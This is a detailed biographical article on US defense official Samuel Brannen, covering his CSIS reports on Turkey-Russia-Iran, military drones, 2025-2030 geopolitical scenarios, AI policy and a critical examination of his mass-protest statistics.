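# Samuel Brannen: his career at the Pentagon and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies

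## Education, Pentagon posts and positions at CSIS

Samuel J. Brannen, who also publishes as Sam Brannen, is an American defense policy official and analyst. He has divided his career between the Pentagon and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. At CSIS he directed the Risk and Foresight Group, which studied long-term trends and built future scenarios. In the spring of 2021 he moved to the Department of Defense as deputy assistant secretary of defense for plans and posture, a post that deals with war plans and the placement of American forces abroad. He has written on subjects including drones, alliances and mass protest.

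### The institutions and the method

The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) is the civilian staff that helps the US defense secretary set policy and oversee the armed forces. Brannen's known Pentagon service was in its policy branch, which is led by an under secretary. Many senior jobs there go to political appointees, who usually leave when a new president takes office. Washington think tanks employ such people both before and after their time in government.

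CSIS, founded in 1962, describes itself as a bipartisan, nonprofit research organization. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, became its chief executive in 2000 and now has emeritus status. CSIS takes no policy positions of its own. *A New Era for U.S. Alliances*, by Bates, Brannen and Kaplan (2020), states in its front matter that the views in a CSIS report belong to its authors, so Brannen's CSIS writing represents only his views and those of his coauthors.

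Strategic foresight, the method behind his later work there, is the structured study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Its common tool is the scenario, an account of one plausible future that analysts write to test plans and assumptions, not to predict what will happen. Bates and colleagues define one such technique, backcasting, in which analysts describe a future, welcome or unwelcome, as if it had already arrived. They then identify the events that allowed it to happen and ask which actions, taken or not taken, would have made it more or less likely. For a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, one of the crises in the same report, analysts would start with the blockade in place and work back through the decisions of the preceding years. The exercise would produce a list of choices still open today, but no probability for a blockade.

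### Education and first posts

The 2020 report on alliances also contains the fullest biography of Brannen. He holds a bachelor's degree in political science from Trinity University and a master's in international affairs from the Elliott School at The George Washington University. The biography omits his graduation years.

By November 2008 CSIS listed him as a fellow in its International Security Program, which works on defense. Two of his colleagues on that list also took senior Pentagon posts in 2021, Kathleen Hicks as deputy secretary of defense and Christine Wormuth as secretary of the Army. His path was common among defense specialists of his generation at CSIS.

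His first known period in government is harder to date. According to the author's note in Brannen (2014), *Dawn or Dusk for Unmanned Systems?*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, he had previously served in OSD's policy branch. The note gives no job title or dates, so he could have served there before or after his 2008 fellowship. According to the later CSIS biography, by 2020 he had spent over 15 years doing long-term planning and advising leaders in government and business, including four defense secretaries. The biography does not name the four or explain in what capacity he advised them.

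By January 2014 he was a senior fellow at CSIS. The author's note lists his subjects as US defense and national security strategy, unmanned systems, and US-Turkey relations. The last two match the subjects of the two CSIS reports connected with his name in 2013 and 2014.

### Turkey, Russia and Iran

The first was a book-length study of Turkey, Russia and Iran, which are neighbors, trading partners and rivals. Turkey belongs to NATO, which Russia regards as its main adversary, and Iran was then under heavy international pressure over its nuclear program. CSIS wanted to know how each government saw the world after the Cold War, and which conditions and interests led the three to align or fall out.

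The two-year project had two phases. According to CSIS's *The Turkey, Russia, Iran Nexus*, a description posted during the project in 2012, the think tank's scholars first examined the domestic and international forces behind each bilateral relationship. They made preliminary judgments about where each relationship was heading, based on where interests met or diverged and on the likely effects of US policy. The Carnegie Corporation of New York supported the second phase, for which CSIS partnered with TEPAV, a Turkish economic policy institute, and the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences. A workshop in Ankara on March 29, 2012 covered economics and energy, and a second in Moscow on June 18 and 19 covered politics and security.

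CSIS also commissioned papers from Turkish, Russian and Iranian analysts. The Iranian papers mattered most because the project had no partner institute and held no workshop in Iran. The project's design was stronger on Turkish and Russian thinking than on Iranian thinking, although the study was meant to give all three equal weight.

After 18 months, CSIS issued an abbreviated edition of *The Turkey, Russia, Iran Nexus*, with an executive summary and a chapter on the strategies the three governments used to manage their differences and keep cooperating. The full report, which CSIS lists under Alterman, Barnett and colleagues, added case studies on the Middle East, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Its recommendations were meant to help US policymakers calibrate and balance relations with each of the three countries while allowing for the interests of other major powers. The American interests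 at stake included the effects of the war in Syria, the stability of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Caucasus, a diverse energy supply, and keeping Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Brannen was probably an editor on the project. Stephen Flanagan, who held the Henry A. Kissinger Chair at CSIS, led it, and the 2012 description names four other team members but not Brannen. He is listed among the contributors to the finished report, with Jon Alterman, Carolyn Barnett, Andrew Kuchins, Jeffrey Mankoff and Hamre. A German bookseller's record of *Turkey, Russia, Iran Nexus* names him as editor, and an American one lists the paperback under Brannen and Hamre, with a copyright date of November 25, 2013. He most likely joined after the workshops and prepared the volume for publication, but the booksellers' records are weak evidence for this and don't support crediting him with the project's design.

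### Unmanned systems

The work on drones was much more clearly his own. An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard, and human operators controlled most of those in American service in 2014 by radio or satellite. Brannen opened his January 2014 article by complaining that reporters had written about a "drone war" of missile strikes and missed the larger change. He wrote that drones had flown tens of thousands of hours of quiet observation for each missile launched, and that the real novelty was that commanders could watch a battlefield live and act on what they saw. He thought the United States led the world in this and was about to squander its lead.

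Brannen was responding to the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap*, a plan for fiscal years 2013 to 2038 that the department had released two days before Christmas. He credited the plan with describing missions beyond counterterrorism but objected that it had no strategy or money behind it. Pentagon spending on unmanned systems had fallen for three years, with a likely drop of 33.4 percent from fiscal year 2013 to 2014.

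He expected the fall to continue because of how the Pentagon had bought the drones. Few were "programs of record", which have an established place in the department's regular plans and budget. Nearly all the money came from a separate account for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that account was about to shrink. Drones also had little support from senior generals and admirals, so they were among the first things the services cut when they had to choose between drones and personnel, readiness or major combat units. Brannen forecast that if nothing changed, the US military would have the same unmanned systems in 2025 as in 2014, but fewer of them.

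He argued that U.S. export policy made matters worse. The United States shared its largest drones with only a few allies, and several others had responded by building their own or buying from suppliers such as Israel. Meanwhile, China, Russia and Iran were developing drones and selling them abroad.

Some of his remedies were procedural. He wanted unmanned systems brought into the Pentagon's planning and budgeting process, in which the roadmap carried no official weight. RAND, a research organization, had studied the Navy's missions and functions to find those better suited to an unmanned surface vessel than a crewed one, and he proposed applying the same test across the department to decide where unmanned systems were worth having. He also called for many more experiments, especially with crewed and uncrewed machines working together, and for a plan to draw on commercial firms, since Amazon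 had just announced that it hoped to deliver packages by drone.

Seven weeks later, on February 27, 2014, CSIS published *Sustaining the U.S. Lead in Unmanned Systems: Military and Homeland Considerations through 2025*, which made the same military argument at greater length. Brannen, Griffin and McCormick (2014) also discussed drones in American skies, where they expected police forces, companies and private individuals to start using them. Defense Daily's *Think Tank Warns Pentagon At Risk Of Falling Behind On Unmanned Systems* quotes the report's warning that the United States risked losing its lead "despite its commanding head start".

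The main organizational proposal was a Defense Unmanned Systems Office. Nextgov's *Study* (2014) reported on it that May. The article names neither Brannen nor the report's title, but its subject and date fit, and in it Ethan Griffin, a colonel on a fellowship at CSIS, explained the proposal. A two-star general or admiral would run the office and report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. The office would monitor all the services' research, development and testing budgets for unmanned systems and advise the deputy secretary on them. Griffin argued that tight budgets made direction from the top more important, because experiments and talks with industry could continue in lean years and show where to spend when funds returned. Representative Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican, put the recommendation into a bill on April 28, two months after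 the report came out.

There were reasonable arguments on the other side. The roadmap said tight budgets left room mainly for modernizing what the services already had, with a few high-end aircraft for defended airspace. Brannen called this "dangerously ambiguous", but slow, unarmored surveillance drones that had flown over Afghanistan with little opposition were a doubtful purchase for a war against a state with modern air defenses. Not everyone agreed that the services needed a new office to make them cooperate, either. At a CSIS panel on May 8, Navy captain Chris Corgnati said their cooperation on remotely piloted aircraft was as good as it had ever been. But he also put the Navy "probably a decade" behind the Air Force in using such aircraft, which lends some support to the report's complaint that the services lacked a common strategy.

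In early 2014 Brannen was writing about money, numbers and organization, and hardly at all about autonomy, the ability of a system to choose and carry out some actions without a human directing each one. His article mentions it once, noting that the Navy's experimental X-47B had landed on an aircraft carrier by itself. The CSIS summary of the February report does not mention it. In July 2014 he returned to naval drones in an article with Michael Horowitz, *Beyond UCLASS*, whose title refers to the Navy's program for a carrier-based drone.

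His warning about foreign competitors has held up well. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) found that China had far outpaced the United States in developing and producing drones, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Policy has since turned toward autonomy. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

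### Return to CSIS

It is unclear what Brannen did between the summer of 2014 and 2019. His CSIS biography mentions business leaders, which suggests he did some advisory work in the private sector, but it names no firm and gives no dates.

By 2019 he was leading the Risk and Foresight Group and was again a senior fellow in the International Security Program. That year he published *The Age of Leaderless Revolution*, a commentary on the protests of 2019, as the group's leader. The post brought him a wider audience than his drone work had. His page on the website of KCRW, a Los Angeles public radio station, lists appearances on the political program *Left, Right & Center* during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. In 2020 his group issued its scenarios for the geopolitics of 2025 to 2030.

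His last article for War on the Rocks before he entered government came out on March 26, 2021, weeks before he started work at the Defense Department. He wrote it with Sarah Ladislaw and Lachlan Carey, who had both helped with the CSIS alliances workshop the previous year, and it was about how the department could move "from abstraction to action" on climate change, according to War on the Rocks' *Samuel Brannen*.

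### Deputy assistant secretary for plans and posture

A release from the Department of Defense (2021) lists Brannen among the officials sworn in between March 30 and May 10, 2021. The later date of July 2021 probably comes from *Brannen Sworn In as Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (2021), a notice that the trade association AFCEA published on July 8, at least eight weeks after he took the oath. The release also lists Colin Kahl, the new under secretary of defense for policy, who headed the branch in which Brannen would work.

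A deputy assistant secretary of defense is a senior civilian who runs one policy office within OSD. Brannen's office had two subjects. The first was contingency plans, which the regional military commands write for crises or wars that may never happen. Civilians in OSD draft the defense secretary's guidance on what the commands should plan for and under which assumptions, and they review the plans, so that these also serve the government's political aims.

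The second subject was force posture, meaning where in the world a country has forces, bases and access agreements. *Caroline Zier*, a biography from the Leadership Council for Women in National Security (LCWINS), gives an idea of the work. Zier was director for global posture in OSD's policy branch from 2018 to 2021, and her team oversaw and managed the forces and their footprint. The two subjects are related because a plan that needs fighter aircraft within days is useless unless a nearby country has agreed to host them.

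The office came under the assistant secretary of defense for strategy, plans and capabilities, a post that Mara Karlin held for part of the Biden administration. When Karlin returned to Brookings, the think tank said her duties had included advising the defense secretary on the forces, plans and posture that the national defense strategy required. Brookings also credits her with leading the development and implementation of the 2022 strategy. Brannen's office handled two of the subjects she oversaw, but his own role in the strategy, or in any particular plan or basing decision, is unknown.

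His views on such planning shortly before he took the job are better documented. In December 2020 Bates and colleagues recommended that the government extend contingency planning beyond the Pentagon to the State Department, key allies, non-governmental organizations and private companies. They reasoned that alliances are only as strong as the preparation that precedes a crisis. An ally that first learns during an emergency what the United States expects of it has little time to settle who will bear which risks. They also wanted the military, diplomatic and economic shift toward the Indo-Pacific to continue. The proposals came out of a workshop of 60 experts from both parties, so they were not Brannen's alone. Because war plans are secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether he acted on any of the proposals in office.

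It is unclear when Brannen left the Pentagon or what he has done since. According to a list posted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Rafael F. Leonardo took the oath for the same position in January 2025, but someone else may have held it between them. Brannen moved between the Pentagon and CSIS at least twice, from OSD to CSIS by January 2014 and back in 2021. If his earlier Pentagon service followed the 2008 fellowship, he moved from CSIS to the Pentagon twice. CSIS now lists him as a former senior fellow and former director of the Risk and Foresight Group.

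## The Risk and Foresight Group and its scenarios for 2025-2030

The Risk and Foresight Group worked for leaders in government and business. According to its page on the CSIS website, its analysts continuously scanned for changes in population, resources, technology, information, security and governance. They looked at both near-term geopolitical risk and the period from 2030 to 2050 and beyond. The group was also meant as a place to experiment with methods, including scenarios, modeling, simulation and games.

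Its regular products included *Strategic Insights*, a newsletter that covered one pressing geopolitical risk every two weeks, and the Global Security Forum, an annual gathering of security experts from both parties. It also ran Seven Revolutions, a research project and live presentation on long-term trends. According to CSIS's *Seven Revolutions*, a leaflet from about 2019, CSIS started the project in 1992, so Brannen inherited it. A newer program, the Congressional Foresight Initiative, brought together congressional staff from both parties to discuss long-range trends. CSIS's *Back to (Caring about) the Future* names Elizabeth Hoffman and Erol Yayboke as the initiative's leaders.

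Between May and October 2020, the group released at least five publications with Brannen as an author, on subjects from the course of Covid-19 to the George Floyd protests. The one released on September 16 best shows how the group worked.

### Building the scenarios

In *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030*, Brannen described four ways the rivalry between the United States and China might develop after the pandemic. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works to counter weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the work through its Strategic Trends Division. A CSIS studio turned the scenarios into short videos meant to test policymakers' existing beliefs about the later 2020s.

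Brannen and five colleagues began by reading the literature on geopolitical, military and technological trends. They sorted what they found into a "threat matrix" and looked for trends that would have a large impact and were either highly likely or highly uncertain in their course. Scenario writers usually include the near-certain trends in every scenario, because any plausible future has to include them, and vary the uncertain ones from one scenario to the next.

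Brannen then interviewed defense and security experts, including some from the Department of Defense. The interviews were semi-structured, so he could follow up on answers to his prepared questions. A questionnaire sent beforehand helped show where the experts agreed and differed, and he used the interviews to find out why they differed. The interviews were unclassified and held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The team kept revising the matrix as the interviews went on.

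Finally, they used the two most uncertain high-impact trends as the axes of a grid. Each axis has two ends, so the grid has four boxes, each the starting point for one scenario. The method is called deductive because analysts fix the boxes first and then work out what each world would contain.

China's global influence illustrates these steps. Based on the literature on China's economy and armed forces, it would rank high in impact. Its direction was much harder to predict in 2020. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at CSIS, wrote that year that China's economy was unlikely to keep growing as it had, while other analysts expected it to be the first to recover from the pandemic. An interviewer would ask each side for the basis of its view. If the answers left the question open, the trend would stay in the uncertain part of the matrix and could become an axis, with a strong China at one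 end and a diminished one at the other. The team could then ask how North Korea, for example, would behave in each case. Gray zone activity, meaning coercion short of armed conflict, by contrast increased in all four scenarios, so it could not have distinguished them.

The team built the grid on American and Chinese influence and on how the two countries dealt with each other, so it could hardly have avoided Brannen's conclusion that these variables would do most to shape the world's key regions. The independent support for choosing them comes from the interviews, which are confidential.

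### The four worlds

The four scenarios differ most clearly in whether each of the two countries is strong or weak. When both are strong, they compete harder but can still cooperate on a few shared global interests. Their relationship remains intertwined in every scenario.

In the scenario where a strong United States faces a weaker China, room for cooperation is just as limited, and North Korea is more willing to negotiate over its weapons. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing stops intensifying only in the scenario where Chinese influence falls most, which is probably this one. Even here, Brannen thought the United States could gain a lasting advantage in shaping China's behavior only through allies and partners, and only if they judged an American-led order better for them than a Chinese-led or non-aligned one.

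In the scenario with a strong China and a weak United States, even selective cooperation ends. Iran is most aggressive when it senses that the American commitment to the Middle East is weakening, and violent extremist groups try to consolidate in regions where the United States seems to be retreating.

The most dangerous scenario is the one in which the United States and China have both lost influence and the recovery from Covid-19 has gone badly. Brannen expected the risk of conventional or nuclear war to rise as American influence fell, and he rated it especially high in this scenario, where China could not maintain much order either.

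Across the four scenarios, American alliances generally held, though they were steadier in Europe than in Asia or the Middle East. Russia also remained the most troublesome country for the United States and its allies, despite its relative economic decline. The United States and China did not have a fully cooperative relationship in any of the scenarios.

Brannen thought the most likely world order was "a loose multipolarity", in which India, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and others would follow their own foreign policies and so dilute or balance the power of the United States and China. He considered American dominance or a new Cold War between two blocs less likely. He was more tentative about ties between China and Russia, writing that they might have reached a peak that would be hard to sustain. He described Russia as continually adjusting its policy according to how strong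 it felt relative to China and to the United States.

### Military technology

Brannen expected military uses of technology to be "more likely to be evolutionary than revolutionary" between 2025 and 2030. He did not rule out a technological surprise. He thought one was in many ways inevitable, though nobody could say exactly what it would be. He listed three technologies to watch, in order of their likely strategic importance:

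1. hypersonic weapons, both conventional and nuclear, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way
2. autonomous systems
3. synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms or their parts for a chosen purpose

Brannen had hardly discussed autonomy in his 2014 work on drones, but six years later it was second on his list. He thought strategic surprise was especially likely in outer space, and he worried that a clash there or in another domain could escalate unintentionally.

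Two months earlier, CSIS's *Covid-19 Reshapes the Future* (2020), which he wrote with Stirling Haig, Habiba Ahmed and Henry Newton, had predicted that the cost of the pandemic would squeeze defense budgets around the world. Armed forces short of money might then surprise their rivals by how soon they gave up old equipment and adopted newer technology, including autonomous systems.

### Brannen's views and his colleagues'

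Others at CSIS shared much of the thinking about a fragmenting world. Earlier in 2020, Brannen had asked four colleagues how Covid-19 could affect geopolitics to 2030 and beyond. In *World Order after Covid-19*, Kathleen Hicks and Seth Jones both expected several centers of power. Hicks thought the talk in Washington of "great power competition" hid the importance of countries such as France, Germany, India and Japan. Jones expected the centers of power to line up by type of government, with the United States and Europe on one side and Russia and China on the other.

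Brannen posed the question but signed none of the four answers, which differed more on alliances. Jones thought the American system could stay robust, partly because a future administration of either party was likely to favor it. Rebecca Hersman, who directed the CSIS project on nuclear issues, expected alliances to weaken as Europeans hedged against unpredictable American leadership. The opening summary follows Jones's view: alliances hold, but allies choose more selectively when to align with Washington.

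His own position is easier to find in the July report, where he and his coauthors accepted that the world was fragmenting, with neither the United States nor China in the lead. They added that the result would "not necessarily be a multipolar order", because its organizing principles were still unclear. By September he was calling loose multipolarity the most likely outcome, though the qualifier "loose" kept some of the earlier doubt.

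The alliances report that followed in December took up his point that the United States needed partners to influence China. At a half-day online workshop on September 30, three groups of experts each worked on one crisis. One was the Chinese blockade of Taiwan, set in 2025. Another was a climate disaster in 2030, with two million people living in camps along the US-Mexico border. In the third, Russian interference in an American election had led to a conflict in cyberspace and in orbit.

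The Taiwan group reached the bleakest conclusion about allies. Bates and colleagues reported that the group expected only Japan to see an attack on Taiwan as a direct threat to its interests and be ready to act with the United States. South Korea, Australia and the countries of Southeast Asia had less at stake. The group thought that standing aside would greatly damage American credibility in the region, and that trying and failing to defend Taiwan would damage it more.

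The remedies included a wider Five Eyes (the intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and a standing group of about ten democracies. Brannen presented the findings. The participants included Hicks and Mara Karlin, who later oversaw his Pentagon office. The report doesn't name the people it quotes, so it's impossible to tell which contributions were Brannen's.

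### Statements on artificial intelligence

Most of what Brannen has published on artificial intelligence (AI) also has coauthors. *Twin Pillars*, a report he wrote with Haig, Schmidt and a third coauthor, described the federal government's record on governing emerging technologies as mixed at best and inadequate for what was coming. It called for policy that would protect both national security and innovation. Brannen presented the findings on January 24, 2020, at an event where Defense Secretary Mark Esper gave the keynote address, according to CSIS's *Global Security Forum* (2020).

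The July report on Covid-19 contains the fullest discussion of what AI could do. Brannen, Haig, Ahmed and Newton expected the pandemic to speed the adoption of AI, above all in health care, where it was already helping to predict infections and trace contacts. They also wrote that society was still "decades away" from automated systems that could run themselves. As evidence, they noted that sudden changes in behavior, such as the panic buying of toilet paper, had confused AI. This was a fair criticism of the systems of 2020 but weak evidence of how fast later ones would improve, and the estimate now looks too long. The group's Seven Revolutions leaflet, from a year or so earlier, was bolder. It predicted a move "in decades ahead" to artificial general intelligence, which it described as human-like. The leaflet is unsigned, so the forecast can't be attributed to Brannen.

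His most specific recommendations came in October 2020 in CSIS's *Promote and Build*, a brief he wrote with Yayboke on governments that use digital tools for political control. They called for clearer international norms on using AI and protecting human rights, and suggested the United Nations' principles on business and human rights as a possible model. They also wanted public and private investment in algorithms whose workings people can explain and in machine learning that preserves privacy. They warned that a "tech divorce" between the United States and China could affect how AI was developed and used. The brief discloses that Facebook had given CSIS money for research on the subject.

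The alliances report also proposed "technology alliances", in which like-minded countries would agree on standards for AI, data privacy, intellectual property and 5G networks. Experts across the workshop had supported this idea too. In these publications Brannen and his coauthors treated AI as a matter of economics, civil liberties and competition between states. They did not discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

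### The scenarios and the events of 2025 and 2026

The period Brannen wrote about has four years left, so any comparison is provisional. What he wrote about the United States and China has held up well so far. In April 2025 each country raised its tariffs on the other above 100 percent, but both cut them within weeks. China's limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, showed how much the two economies still depended on each other. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that October.

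AI has since become part of the US-China relationship. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argued in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that neither country could treat competition alone as a strategy. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, also writing for CNAS, expected a coming Trump-Xi summit to disappoint AI company leaders who wanted the two countries to coordinate the pace of development. All this fits a competitive relationship with a little room for cooperation, though few American analysts in 2020 expected the two countries to become friendly.

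Whether the world is loosely multipolar is still in dispute. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026) published its own four scenarios in January 2026. Three are a minimal order with nobody in charge, a contest between national capitalisms, and a "G2" of managed competition, which would be closer to the two-power world that Brannen thought less likely. In the fourth, technology shapes the future, whereas the CSIS grid had no axis for technology.

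Brannen's suggestion that the relationship between China and Russia might be peaking looks wrong. In February 2022 Xi and Putin announced a friendship with "no limits", and after Russia invaded Ukraine that month, China became its economic lifeline. Trade between the two more than doubled from 2020 to 2024, to about $245 billion. It slipped in 2025 but stayed far above its level when Brannen made the suggestion. He was right that Russia would be the most troublesome country for the United States and its allies, and the invasion is a large part of why its ties with China grew closer.

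Europe has also been less steady than he expected. In January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and other European allies with tariffs to press his claim to Greenland. NATO survived, but Hersman's forecast that Europeans would hedge against Washington now looks more accurate than the summary printed above it.

Military AI is the hardest case to judge. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), from a Harvard study group, found that states had already begun building sophisticated AI into their military postures and decision-making. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) went further and called the spread of modern AI across military operations "a categorically new phase" of warfare. That organization was pressing Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, so it had a reason to stress the break with the past. CNAS (2026) compared AI's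 coming effect on the cognitive side of war to the industrial revolution's effect on physical destruction. It warned of drone swarms too fast for human defenders, and of people unable to supervise everything AI was doing.

Much of that is a forecast, and one could still say that armies are evolving if they gradually add AI to existing drones and command systems. The order of Brannen's list is harder to defend, because drones have changed the war in Ukraine far more than Russia's hypersonic missiles have, and by 2026 the American debate about military technology was largely about AI and autonomy.

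CSIS's *Scenarios That Could Define 2035* (2025), a later exercise by another team at the think tank, gives the standard reply to this kind of scorekeeping by putting better understanding ahead of accurate forecasts. On this view, scenarios should help officials prepare for contingencies, recognize early signs of change and prevent bad outcomes. A scenario may even fail to come true because it helped officials prevent it. No blockade of Taiwan had begun by May 2, 2025, the date of the workshop's fictional briefing, but that counts neither for nor against the exercise.

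The reply is a good one for the four worlds themselves, but the project's success can still be tested by whether it led anyone at the Pentagon to act differently. An official might have dropped a plan that worked in only one of the four worlds, or drawn up a list of warning signs and noticed one early. The videos could have been tested directly by asking viewers about their assumptions before and after watching. What the Defense Threat Reduction Agency did with the work is not publicly known.

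The reply also doesn't cover everything Brannen wrote, because he was making predictions when he called loose multipolarity the most likely outcome and ranked the technologies. The suggestion about China and Russia is a problem even if the study is judged only by how well it prepared planners. The study treated volatility between the two countries as a finding of the whole exercise, so a planner who relied on it would have been less ready for the partnership that followed.

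Brannen soon asked for something closer to forecasting. In January 2021, in CSIS's *A Better Way to Identify and Address Threats to National Security*, he complained that national strategies were often "laundry lists" of threats shaped by the biases of senior leaders. He defined a risk as the probability of a threat combined with its consequences, and wanted White House staff to grade each risk by probability, timeframe and impact, and to revise the list every year. A few months earlier, *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic 2020) had argued for combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Applied to the 2020 study, that would have meant estimating the probability that China and Russia would be closer in 2025 than in 2020, and updating the estimate as evidence came in.

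## Research on mass protests and the technology used in them

Brannen's work on protest began with *The Age of Leaderless Revolution*, a short commentary from the autumn of 2019. The prime ministers of Lebanon and Iraq had just agreed to resign, and Chile's government had canceled a summit of Pacific leaders, all under pressure from crowds with no recognized leaders. Brannen argued that these protests were part of one worldwide change. The protesters were often young, urban and angry about corruption and inequality, and they did not belong to an organized opposition with its own party or ideology to put in power.

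Brannen took his explanation for the protests from Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser and his late colleague at CSIS. In 2008 Brzezinski had described a "global political awakening" in which almost all of humanity was becoming politically active. Brannen added that the internet had amplified this awakening by letting people compare their lives with those of others and gather quickly. Brzezinski had also warned that a crisis of American leadership could threaten global stability. Building on that warning, Brannen argued that leaderless movements grow where people see a lack of leadership, in their own country or internationally. He expected the protests to intensify for years and perhaps decades, and wanted political parties to draw the protesters into talks and elections instead of leaving them to populists and extremists.

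The commentary described a clear, accelerating trend but gave no count of protests. Brannen published a count in March 2020 in CSIS's *The Age of Mass Protests*, which he wrote with Christian Stirling Haig and Katherine Schmidt.

### The 11.5 percent figure

The count came from the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), which uses software to categorize events in news reports from around the world. Brannen said in *Age of Mass Protest*, a CSIS podcast episode about the report, that the team used data from 2009 to 2019. Over that period, mass protests increased by an average of 11.5 percent a year. The Middle East and North Africa had the most protest activity, and sub-Saharan Africa had the fastest growth, at about 23 percent a year.

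Brannen said on the podcast that the figure referred to the number of protests and the number of protesters. These need not rise at the same rate, so it is less clear what was growing. The report's summary also gives no minimum size for a "mass" protest.

If protests grew by exactly 11.5 percent a year, 1,000 in 2009 would become about 2,970 in 2019, nearly three times as many. At 23 percent a year, the number would grow almost eightfold over the same period.

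But an average of yearly changes doesn't determine the total. If protests rose 50 percent one year and fell 27 percent the next, the average change would be 11.5 percent, yet 100 protests would have become only 109.5. Five such pairs of years would raise the total by 57 percent, whereas compound growth of 11.5 percent a year would raise it by 197 percent. The words "across all regions" could also mean that the figure is an average of regional rates, in which a region with few protests counted as much as one with many. The next month Brannen restated the figure as "an annual rate of 11.5 percent", which suggests compound growth, but only the yearly totals could justify that reading.

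The report also called the protests "historically unprecedented in frequency, scope, and size" and said they were larger and more frequent than those of the late 1960s, late 1980s and early 1990s. The count starts in 2009, so it can't support that comparison, and GDELT's data go back only to 1979.

### Whether the rise was real

GDELT counts reported events, so its total can rise because there are more protests or because there is more news about them. If actual protests grew by 5 percent a year and the share that reached the database grew by 6 percent a year, the recorded total would grow by just over 11 percent a year. Over ten years, actual protests would increase by 63 percent.

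A common correction is to compare the amount of protest news with the amount of some other kind of news. Good Authority's *The George Floyd protests generated more media coverage than any protest* compared the number of articles about protest with the number about politics in NewsBank, a news archive that had added many sources over 20 years. It is unclear whether Haig, Schmidt and Brannen made such a correction, since neither the report's summary nor Brannen's description of the data on the podcast mentions one.

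*Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed check of GDELT's protest data, opens with the CSIS report and The Economist's article about it. The researchers extracted 379,747 supposed protest events in six European countries from 2015 to 2020. Four people checked a random sample of 1,000 against the news stories behind them and could confirm only 448. Many of the stories had nothing to do with protest. In other cases the software recorded the wrong location, and it placed many Hong Kong protests in the United Kingdom. Such an error could distort regional results for 2019, when Hong Kong had some of the world's largest demonstrations.

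False entries alone wouldn't produce a trend. If half the entries were wrong every year, the growth rate would stay the same, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no pattern in the errors that would rule out comparisons over time. Changes in the database are a bigger worry. GDELT does not make clear how its list of sources has changed, and a new version with a different structure starts in 2015. Hoffmann and colleagues thought a study across both versions might be impossible, and shortened the period of their own study. The decade in the CSIS study includes 2015, which matters if the authors combined the two versions.

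Other counts also suggest that protests increased. The Mass Mobilization Project recorded more than 10,000 protests against governments in 162 countries between 1990 and 2018, each with at least 50 people. Its entries include each protest's size and the protesters' demands, which makes it less likely to count events that never happened. David Clark, a political scientist who works on the project, said in Binghamton University's *Hit the streets* that four of the biggest years in the data had come since 2015. Another analysis, summarized in Democracy Digest's *Demands for 'real democracy' drive historic age of protest*, found that the number of protest movements had tripled in less than 15 years, or grown roughly 8 percent a year. Protest very probably increased during the 2010s, but the 11.5 percent figure is more precise than the evidence supports.

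Most of the report's readers accepted the number. The Economist headlined its article "Political protests have become more widespread and more frequent", and Hoffmann and colleagues later cited that article as an example of using GDELT data unfiltered. *The Future of Public Activism*, a paper by the National Intelligence Council, the US intelligence community's center for long-term analysis, gives the 11.5 percent figure without any caution about the data. The socialist magazine Jacobin also took up the findings of what it called a "national security think tank". Its article *A Brief Intermission in the Age of Unrest* treated the pandemic as a pause before an era of explosive change. In *Taking to the streets*, an article for the University of Canberra, Hare (2020) pointed out that women had been central to many of the movements, although the report did not focus on them.

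### Causes

*The Age of Mass Protests* found that grievances centered on ineffective governance and corruption. On the podcast, Brannen listed real or perceived economic inequality first. In April he began with a lack of economic opportunity, which he traced in many cases to the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. These explanations overlap, but they leave unclear whether a government should address jobs or corruption first.

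They also cover very different protests. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), another Washington think tank, described Indians defending their constitution's secular principles against the ruling party, and Iranians whose anger over gas prices quickly turned into demands for a new political system. "Ineffective governance" fits both cases, but it is broad enough to fit almost any protest.

Haig, Schmidt and Brannen expected slower economic growth, climate change and foreign disinformation to bring more people onto the streets. They also named three "catalyzing factors" that could either intensify the trend or make it easier to manage:

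1. the use of technology by both protesters and governments
2. the tension between democratic and authoritarian government as countries shift between them
3. the need for governments and citizens to understand and respond to each other better

### Technology

Brannen considered online organizing the most important change of the previous ten years. The civil rights and Vietnam War marches had required leaders, an organization and printed pamphlets. By 2019 about 4 billion people were online, and someone could start a demonstration by posting in a channel on Telegram, a messaging app. Encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them, made this relatively safe. Brannen also thought that arrests and police brutality sometimes strengthened a protest movement, especially one without leaders.

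This explanation is hard to test with the report's own data. The spread of the internet increased the amount of news GDELT could process, so internet use and recorded protests would have risen together even if protests had become no easier to organize.

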